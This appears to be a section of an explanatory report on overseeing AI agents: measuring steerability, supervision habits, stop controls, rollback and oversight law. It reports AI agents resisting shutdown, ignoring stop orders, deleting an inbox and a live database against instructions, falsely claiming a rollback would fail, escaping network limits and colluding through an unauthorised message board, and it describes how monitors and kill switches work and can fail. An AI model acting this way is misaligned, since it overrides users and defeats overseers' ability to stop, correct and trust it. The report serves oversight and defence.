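The final result does not reveal everything about how well an agent took a correction. An assistant might move the meeting to the right day but forward internal notes on the way. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* proposes comparing the whole path. The measure sets the modified trajectory τ′, which the agent follows after the user intervenes, against a reference trajectory τ*, which reflects the change the user intended:

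S(H, C) = E[sim(τ′, τ*)].

Here H is the user, C is the agent, sim measures similarity, and E is the average over control points and interventions. The result is called response steerability. The definition doesn't specify how to measure similarity, but a simple choice is the share of steps that match.

Suppose five steps remain when the user writes, "Put the bank's letter in my reading folder, and offer the supplier Wednesday instead of Tuesday." The intended trajectory is to archive three newsletters, move the bank's letter to the reading folder and offer Wednesday. The assistant does the first four steps correctly but offers Tuesday, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. If the similarity is 0.6 after a correction in another run, the assistant's response steerability over the two corrections is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7.

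A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because an assistant that ignored the correction, archived the bank's letter and offered Tuesday would still have matched three of the five steps and scored 0.6. If the comparison also includes the 15 steps before the correction, which are the same in every version, the scores rise to 0.95 for the assistant that half complied and 0.90 for the one that ignored the user. Testers should therefore compare only the steps after the correction and report what an agent that ignored it would have scored. They should also give more weight to consequential steps, because a wrong date sent to a supplier matters more than the order in which newsletters are removed.

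The reference trajectory is also a problem because somebody has to write it and several paths may be equally good. The paper proposes the measure but reports no results for any agent. It also suggests a companion measure, structural steerability, which compares the points where an agent lets the user intervene with those an expert would choose. An agent could follow every correction perfectly and still score badly if it first let the user intervene after sending the message.

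A user needs evidence from outside the model to confirm that a correction worked, though this need not be a score. A reply such as "Understood, I'll leave the bank's mail alone" is only more generated text. The user can check the mailbox or the harness's record of the next few actions. One check soon after the correction is not enough for a long run, because compaction can later remove the correction from the agent's context.

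### What experienced users do

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures on how people supervise agents in practice. The figures cover Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that approve every action automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (750 sessions) |
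| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The company sees the rising rate of interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

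The figures show that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they supervise better, because nobody knows how many interruptions were needed. Suppose that all users interrupt half of the turns that go wrong and no others. If 10% of a beginner's turns go wrong, the beginner interrupts 5% of all turns. If an experienced user sets harder tasks and 18% of turns go wrong, that user interrupts 9%. The two are equally vigilant, but the experienced user misses more mistakes. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation, along with default settings that push new users towards approvals.

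The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it long before reaching 750.

Not every interruption is a correction. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone. To find out whether experience improves supervision, a tester would have to plant mistakes in live runs, then record what share of the mistakes users stop in time and how often users stop runs that are going well. The closest direct evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues,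 in which people with more experience of agents were no better at fixing silent defects, though 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

An agent can also stop by itself, so the user doesn't have to notice when to step in. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% sought approval. Such stops are useful when the agent has good reason to be uncertain and asks at the right time, but Anthropic did not measure whether either was true.

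The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give a closer view of experienced supervision, and 13 of the 17 developers had programmed for at least seven years. They set limits in advance, planned with the agent, occasionally monitored it, and above all reviewed its output afterwards. Because full review took too long, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
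- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, summaries and stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know, as when one developer shipped a feature in Go, a language he or she had not known a month before.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Each saves time when the agent is right, but other experiments show how the first two can fail. Some users of Magentic-UI found that the agent ignored their changes to the plan, and the silent defects in the Python experiment all passed the tests. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because it replaces checking where the supervisor is least able to spot a mistake.

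### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and loses touch with what is happening. The operator is then least prepared to step in when the machine fails. A user whose agent has written every reply to a supplier for a year may no longer know which terms are normal, and so miss a reply that gives too much away.

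Mitchell and colleagues argue that this irony applies to agents and that overseeing them degrades the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives. They lose situation awareness as they switch from doing a task to watching it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes them less likely to question what they see. Newcomers to a field may never acquire these abilities.

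Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, approvals from inattentive users may teach a model to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage users to pay even less attention. They suggest this loop is possible but do not show that it has happened.

Their argument combines findings about agents with much older findings about other kinds of automation, and the two support different parts of it.

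| Claim | Evidence from people who use AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors miss errors and stay confident | Experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Research on automation bias |
| Attention fades when things go well | A comparison of a few tasks in the Python experiment | Research on complacency with reliable machines |
| Supervisors lose their grasp of the work | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Research on operators who are "out of the loop" |
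| Skills decline over time | Users' own reports | Studies of deskilling, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models |

The evidence about agents is strongest for what happens within a session and weakest for lasting decline in skill. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described feeling distant from code they had not written. One spent a long time understanding the agent's work just to change something as small as a font size. But a programmer who inherits a colleague's code has the same trouble, so it need not mean a loss of skill. The interviews took place once and did not test anyone's ability. They are also not a fully independent source for the argument, because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

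In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results fit another part of the argument, that supervision depends on knowing how to do the work. If using agents erodes that knowledge, supervision should suffer. Whether and how quickly this happens will remain unknown until somebody tests the same people repeatedly over months or years.

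### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues recommend some measures to keep supervisors alert during a session and others to protect their skill over time. To keep supervisors alert, organisations can use the deliberate friction and planted errors they propose for approvals, enforce breaks, divide long runs into shifts and move people between tasks. To protect their skill, supervisors would regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to tell fluent output from correct output. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against giving the job to someone who benefits when the output passes, or rewarding supervisors for volume.

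An organisation can check whether supervision is working by watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data. Such measures can also become unreliable once reviewers know about them, because a reviewer can leave a window open without reading it. Most of these ideas come from research on other systems, and the paper does not test them with agents.

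One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that safety frameworks and laws already require oversight, and that people with conflicting needs will never agree on what a perfect agent should do. Training on users' ratings is not a reliable way to make agents better aligned if those users have stopped paying attention.

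Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that using them takes the same attention and judgement that are in decline, and that no interface can fix a supervisor's tiredness or lack of the right expertise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that saved time without making people meaningfully more accurate, which supports this argument.

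The hardest objection to dismiss is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Yet participants in the Python experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice or the feedback may have helped, though their confidence did not match their results any better. People seldom get such feedback in ordinary use, because a missed mistake may not surface for months. The exercises without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend could supply some of it, and organisations that kept the results would also see whether skills are declining.

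## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

When a correction fails, the user can still end the run. This is harder than closing an ordinary program because an agent rarely runs in one place. In the inbox example, the interface is on the user's phone, the harness may run on a home computer, the model runs in a data centre, and the mailbox belongs to another company. A stop command acts in only one of these places, so processes running elsewhere can continue.

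### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Where the stop acts | What it does | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Adds the word "stop" to the model's context | Everything, if the message arrives late or the model does not act on it |
| Interface button | Sends a signal to the harness | Everything, if the signal does not arrive; otherwise the current tool |
| Harness process | Ends the program that runs the agent's loop | Scripts the agent has started, and work at other services |
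| Model access | Refuses further requests to the model | The harness, and any script that does not need the model |
| Credentials | Make the mail service reject the agent's login | The model, the harness, and access to other accounts |
| Network links | Cut the agent's computer off from other machines | Changes to local files, and work that outside services have already accepted |
| Delegated tasks | Stop the other agents to which the first gave work | Any agent that nobody has listed |
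| Queued work | Removes jobs that have not started | Jobs that have |

Typing "stop" is the least reliable of these ways to stop an agent. If the harness reads new messages only between tasks, the agent will finish its current task before it receives the message. Even if the message arrives in time, the model still has to act on it. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*. A dependable stop therefore has to work without the model's cooperation.

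A button can meet that requirement if the harness checks before every tool call whether anyone has pressed it, and if the signal reaches the harness. If the connection between the phone and the home computer fails while the assistant is deleting mail, the user faces what ISO/IEC call an out of control state, even though the button on the screen looks unchanged.

Ending the harness process stops the loop, since nothing then calls the model or executes its requests. But if the harness has already started a background script that the model wrote, such as one that archives every message containing the word "invoice", the script can finish without either of them. Many servers also restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so someone who kills a continuously running agent may find it running again a minute later.

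Withdrawing an agent's credentials blocks it at the system it could harm. If the mail service rejects the agent's login, neither the model nor a leftover script can delete another message. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and authenticated sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius". Each of these is a way into a system, and someone may have to revoke them separately. For example, an OAuth grant lets a program use an account without the password, so changing the password may leave the grant in force.

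Delegated and queued tasks can outlast the agent that created them. If the assistant has asked a second agent to find a new meeting room, stopping the assistant does not stop the search unless the harness tracks delegated tasks and passes the stop order on. Galtea's *Cancel a job*, a documentation page for a service that runs AI jobs in batches, describes a typical arrangement for queued jobs. Cancelling a waiting job removes it from the queue, so it never runs. Cancelling a job that has already started sends it a signal, and the job starts no new work after its next checkpoint, but whatever it has created by then remains.

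For the inbox, it makes sense to revoke the agent's access to the mail account first and then deal with the harness, the scripts and the queue. This may leave a meeting only partly rescheduled, but that is usually a smaller problem than further deletions. Stopping the agent should also not erase the harness's log, since somebody will need it to find out what to undo.

### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. In a post on X on 23 February, which PC Gamer quotes, she wrote that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox at speed. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she had to run to the desktop computer that hosted the agent, a Mac mini, to stop it.

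Yue posted that she had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She also published screenshots of her stop messages, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes that the much larger volume of mail in her real inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when the harness summarised its history.

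Other details are less certain. Channel15's blog post *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails and quotes the instruction as "don't action until I tell you to". It also reports that Yue sent her stop messages through the messaging service Telegram, and that its connection to the agent failed to register them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Yue's own description of watching the deletions is better evidence that some took place, but it does not establish how many emails were deleted or whether she recovered them.

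Compaction plausibly explains the missing approval step, and Wang and colleagues later saw the same thing happen in their experiment with a nearly identical instruction. But it doesn't explain the failed stop well, because Yue sent her stop messages while the deletions were under way, and a summary written before then could not have removed those messages. Either the harness did not pass the messages to the model in time, or the model received them and continued. Slashdot's account of "ignored" prompts fits both possibilities, while Channel15's fits only the first.

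If the harness held the messages back, it needs a stop signal that bypasses the ordinary message queue. If the model read them and carried on, faster delivery would not help, and the harness itself has to detect a stop order and block further tool calls. A harness that does both would cover either case, without anyone having to work out how the model interpreted the messages.

Training can reduce the first failure. In a post about long-running models, OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them for this produced a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. The company also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, pauses the session if the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, and lets the user decide whether to continue. Such a monitor might have paused Yue's agent before she noticed anything, but it would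 still have needed a working way to pause the run, which her phone lacked.

Yue's weeks of successful use were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If only a large inbox causes compaction, runs on a small inbox can't show what happens after compaction. Similarly, runs that the user never interrupts can't show whether the stop command works. A user can test the command on the first day by giving the agent a long, harmless task, such as listing every newsletter from the past ten years, and using a phone to tell it to stop halfway through.

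The user ended the deletions by stopping the harness process, which worked because the computer was close enough to run to. For an agent on a rented server, the user would need a remote way to end the process. Revoking the agent's access on the mail provider's website might have been quicker in either case, because that does not go through the agent.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In September 2026, one of its internal research models found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI attributed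 part of the trouble to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

On 9 November 2026, the company announced a central stop for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt the model's output. The stop works at the level of model access, in these steps, which Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out:

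1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to end the job, it sends the number to Control Room with an order to terminate.
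5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the inference engine refuses its further requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because many people write research code and it changes often. A stop that relied on each researcher's code could fail wherever somebody had left it out or broken it, whereas all requests for model output pass through a few central routes. If Control Room itself fails, the inference engine refuses every request. This behaviour, known as failing closed, prevents an attacker or an accident from removing the stop by disabling the service. It also means that a fault in one service can halt all research that depends on a model, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep that service reliable and may tempt its staff to build ways around it.

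#### What 35 seconds allows

The 35 seconds is a maximum. According to the company's statement to the press, it runs from when Control Room receives the order to when the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache of recent answers, which the inference engine uses so that it does not have to query Control Room every time. A job that has just received permission can therefore continue briefly after Control Room withdraws the permission. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

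At two actions a second, a job can complete up to 2 × 35 = 70 more actions after the order to stop. A single agent that has to call a model before each action would rarely be that fast, but a job with a hundred agents reaches this rate if each acts once every 50 seconds.

Time spent detecting the problem and deciding to intervene adds to this. The table applies the same rate of two actions a second to three intervals.

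| Interval | Length | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| From the order to the halt, at most | 35 seconds | 70 |
| A team's investigation of a possible false alarm, if it takes half an hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| From the alert to the manual shutdown in September | About 2.5 hours | About 18,000 |

The last two rows are illustrations, since nobody outside the company knows how fast the September run was acting. They show that most of the delay can come before anyone gives the order to stop, so Control Room would have shortened the September incident a great deal only if somebody had given that order promptly. In its announcement, OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", which makes the decision and the order sound like the same moment. But a reviewer who has decided to stop a job may still have to find out how to do it and whether they are allowed to.

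The harm from 70 actions depends on what they are, since archiving 70 newsletters is a nuisance but sending even one message can disclose a secret. Limiting the rate of dangerous actions reduces the harm an agent can do during the delay. If the harness allows one deletion every ten seconds, an agent can delete at most four messages in 35 seconds, however quickly the model produces requests.

#### What Control Room leaves running

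Revoking a research job's authorisation stops it from getting instructions from the model through the controlled system, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may continue. A script that the model wrote earlier could finish, and data that the job has already sent elsewhere stays there. Each stop applies to one job number, so if an incident involves several jobs, somebody has to identify all of them.

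CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system under different conditions, so the maximum of 35 seconds is the company's own claim. Nor has it published how often the system has stopped a job, or how often it did so after a false alarm. The design is convincing for research inside OpenAI, which is what it covers. According to Raj, the company has separate tools for taking down the models that serve its customers. The user of an email assistant can't use either system, and still needs a way to stop the agent at the harness or the mail account.

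### Shutdown drills

An organisation can find out whether its stops work by testing them before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it is no longer doing anything and can no longer access any system. The access check is as important as the activity check because an inactive agent that still has its login may only be waiting for a tool to return a result.

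The article argues that organisations must run the drill with agents working together. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary office assistants. But the incident does show why a drill that stops one agent at a time can miss a problem, since a stopped agent may already have passed its task to another.

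A drill for the inbox assistant could start with a harmless task, run on a test account, that includes a background script, a delegated search and a few messages in the outbox. Someone who did not set up the task orders the stop at an unannounced moment. The tester then finds the time of the last action in the mail and calendar services' logs, because the harness cannot log what happens after it has ended. The tester also tries the agent's old credentials to see whether they still work, and checks the next day whether a schedule has restarted anything.

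Suppose the stop order goes out at 14:00:00. The model produces its last text at 14:00:20, the script archives its last message at 14:06, and the mail server sends a queued reply at 15:00. If the organisation measures only the model, it will record a stop time of 20 seconds, even though the reply went out to its recipient an hour after the order.

The article also says that organisations should give agents no access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Drills cannot provide that certainty. As with other rare faults, 59 successful drills in a row are still consistent with a stop that fails almost one time in twenty. Drills are better evidence about mechanisms that do not depend on the model obeying. If the mail service rejects a revoked login every time, there is little reason to expect the model's behaviour to change that. But a model that has obeyed a typed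 order 59 times may still fail the sixtieth, when its context is full. The article comes close to this point when it notes that an instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools.

Drills also test the people involved. The September run went on partly because staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. An organisation can find such confusion by holding a drill at night or when the usual supervisor is away.

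### The advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, where necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model.

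Most of the advice concerns preparations that make such a stop possible. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that cover only its task and expire soon. If the email assistant works under its user's login, nobody can block the assistant without also locking out the user. If somebody overlooks a credential during a stop, it will soon expire. For riskier uses, the NCSC advises running agents in a sandbox that refuses network connections by default and allows only those the task needs. The organisation then has a list of the connections to cut when it stops an agent.

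The advice also recommends running the agent separately from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. The stop mechanism, like permission settings, should be kept where the agent cannot change it, even by accident. The NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, and notes that agents can find weaknesses in the technical controls around them.

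Another recommendation is that when an agent communicates with other companies' systems, those companies should be able to tell easily whose agent it is. A supplier who receives the same invitation every minute can then call the right person to have the agent stopped, and block it at their own mail server in the meantime, even if its owner has not noticed the problem.

Earlier NCSC guidance, written with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, recommends that organisations decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises these questions. Apart from any legal authority, the person named to stop the agent also needs the technical means to do so and permission to use them without calling a meeting.

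The advice gives no time limit for "immediately", and a small firm may be unable to build everything it recommends. A firm that can build only part of it would do well to start with separate, narrow credentials, because they limit what an agent can do both before and after a stop. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an August statement that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough, which is especially true when an action cannot be reversed.

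### Four ways to undo an action

Stopping an agent does not restore the messages it has already deleted. A system can restore what an agent has changed with saved copies, transactions, delays or compensating actions, but most of these have to be in place before the mistake happens.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring it also removes legitimate changes made since, such as new mail, unless the software can separate the two. Suppose the software saves a copy every T hours and an error occurs at a random moment between two copies. If someone discovers the error t hours later and restores the last good copy, the average amount of legitimate work lost is

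expected loss = T/2 + t.

If the software saves a copy every hour and the user discovers an error after three hours, restoring the last copy from before the error loses an average of three and a half hours of work. Half an hour of that is work done between the copy and the error, and saving copies more often reduces only this part. The software also has to keep the copies long enough. If it keeps them for one day, none will contain a message that the agent deleted two days ago. The agent's credentials should not give it access to the copies, or one mistake could destroy both the data and the copies needed to restore it.

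A transaction groups several changes to a database so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, the database can prepare to delete forty records, check them, and cancel all the deletions if one record turns out to be a customer's contract. Once the database commits the changes, the transaction can no longer undo them. An ordinary transaction also covers only one system, so it can keep two calendar entries consistent but cannot withdraw an email that an assistant sent between the two changes. Other users may have to wait for the records involved, so transactions suit changes that take seconds better than tasks that take an afternoon.

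Delayed execution holds an action for a set time, during which the user can cancel it. If an assistant puts r messages per minute into an outbox that holds each for D minutes, and someone empties the outbox t minutes after the first bad message, then

messages beyond recall = r × max(0, t − D).

If an agent writes two emails a minute, each is held for ten minutes before sending, and the user responds after 15 minutes, ten messages have gone out and 20 are still waiting. Because the hold creates this queue, the user has to cancel the 20 messages as well as stop the agent. If the mail server manages the outbox, it will otherwise send them even after the harness has ended.

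A compensating action offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Database engineers call a chain of steps with matching compensations a saga. Suppose the assistant reserves a room for Wednesday (T₁), cancels Thursday's meeting (T₂) and then fails to send the supplier a new invitation (T₃). The harness runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁.

C₂ reinstates Thursday's meeting, then C₁ releases the room. This order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Even if both compensations succeed, the participants will have received a cancellation and then a new invitation, and one may have given the Thursday slot to someone else.

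Compensations can also go wrong. If the connection fails just after the harness has ordered a refund, the harness may have no record of whether the refund went through, and repeating the order could pay it twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each refund a unique number that the receiving system accepts only once. Writing compensations in advance is also safer than asking the agent to repair the damage, because an improvised repair is another run of the same model, often with the same misunderstanding in its context.

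### A payment, an email and a database

The same mistake can be easy or impossible to reverse depending on when somebody notices it and who holds the result.

| Action | While it is still pending | After it has taken effect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier twice | Cancel the scheduled payment | Ask for a refund | Bank fees, or a bill that went unpaid in the meantime |
| Confirming new prices by email | Remove the reply from the outbox | Send a correction | The supplier's knowledge of what the first message said |
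| Deleting a database | Discard the transaction | Restore a saved copy | The loss of records added after the copy |

Refunding the payment restores the balance only if the supplier agrees to return the money. The user depends on someone outside the system, and if the agent paid a stranger by mistake, that person may refuse. The original payment stays in the accounts, as it should, because an auditor needs to see both the payment and the refund.

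An email is harder to compensate for because its main effect is that somebody has read it. Some mail systems let a sender withdraw an unread message within the same organisation, but not one that has reached a supplier's mail server. The user can send a correction saying they never meant to accept the new prices, but the supplier will still know that the user's assistant was ready to accept them, which may help the supplier in the next negotiation.

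Data is easier to restore if a good copy exists. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases, where an agent can experiment, from live ones.

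Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction in the conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. The separation that Masad announced is a stronger safeguard, because an agent that works on a copy can delete only the copy. The agent's wrong answer about the rollback could have done further harm, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it. After a mistake, it is therefore safer for users to check the database or mail service for what can be restored than to rely on the agent's answer.

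### How to measure a rollback

A test of an undo function has to examine the restored system itself. The tester records the state of a test account, lets an agent make a planted mistake while other people continue to use the account, waits as long as a real user might take to notice, and then triggers the rollback. Two shares describe the result:

recovery = harmful effects reversed / all harmful effects,

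collateral loss = legitimate changes lost / all legitimate changes.

Suppose an assistant wrongly archives 48 messages and sends two that it should not have sent. A rollback returns all 48 to the inbox but cannot unsend the two, so recovery is 48/50, or 96%. If the user considers each sent message 20 times as harmful as an archived one, weighted recovery is 48 / (48 + 40), or about 55%. A vendor would prefer to advertise the first figure. The weights are a matter of judgement, so a tester should publish a list of the effects that were not undone along with the score.

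A rollback that works ten seconds after a mistake may fail after ten days, because by then the software may have overwritten its saved copies and colleagues may have built on the wrong data. Repeating a rollback test a minute, a day and a month after the mistake would show users how long they have before it becomes permanent.

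## What laws require people to be able to do

Developers and deploying organisations mostly decide for themselves whether an agent has a working stop control or a tested undo function. The EU AI Act makes several parts of control legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, lawmakers have proposed rules for shutting down the largest models, which is a much narrower kind of control.

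### Article 14 clause by clause

Under Article 14, the EU's main provision on human oversight, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can build in the necessary measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

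The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An employer's use of an agent to sort job applications is normally high-risk.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications |
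| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is a rank among applicants, not a chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter invites someone whom the agent rejected |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter stops the agent before it sends a batch of rejections |

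Clause (b) requires the least, because people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it, much as participants in the Python experiment missed most of the silent defects despite a warning. Clause (d) lets the overseer decide to reverse an output, but it doesn't mention the saved copies or delays before sending that would make reversal possible. Clause (e) doesn't define "safe state", though ISO/IEC TS 8200 does.

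The fifth paragraph contains the article's only compulsory approval step. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. Authority matters because a recruiter who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button may press it too late. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *The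 Law of Stop*, however, the Act does not specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may run again.

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement (Annex III), or because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift (Annex I). Article 14 was originally due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

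### How the article fits a general agent

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and clearing an inbox is not a high-risk purpose. Suppose a small firm's email assistant mistakes a job application for advertising and archives it. The applicant loses the chance of a job, as she would if a hiring system had rejected her, but Article 14 probably doesn't apply because nobody intended the assistant to select staff. If the firm deliberately uses the assistant to sort applications, the firm can take on the provider's duties under Article 25, although it may be unable to change how the assistant works. A person who uses the assistant only for private mail is not a deployer under the Act.

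The number of actions causes a different difficulty. Clause (d) concerns the decision to override an output "in any particular situation", which suits a recruiter who considers one rejection at a time. If an agent takes 3,000 actions in a day and the overseer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes

3,000 × 10 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3 hours.

The requirement that oversight be proportionate allows other methods, such as approving only consequential actions, reviewing batches or stopping a whole run. Clauses (a) and (e) already fit an agent fairly well, since a person can monitor and interrupt a run without judging every step. Clauses (c) and (d) fit less well because harm may come from a pattern across many outputs, as when the research-group leader's agent turned away mostly students.

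The article also sets no success rate. An employer could appoint a trained recruiter, give her a stop button and show her every rejection, and she might still miss most of the mistaken ones. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that she corrects.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover any company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

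Each company would have to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. The company would carry out any order itself. The department would not get direct access to the company's servers or its own kill switch, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

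The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
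- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

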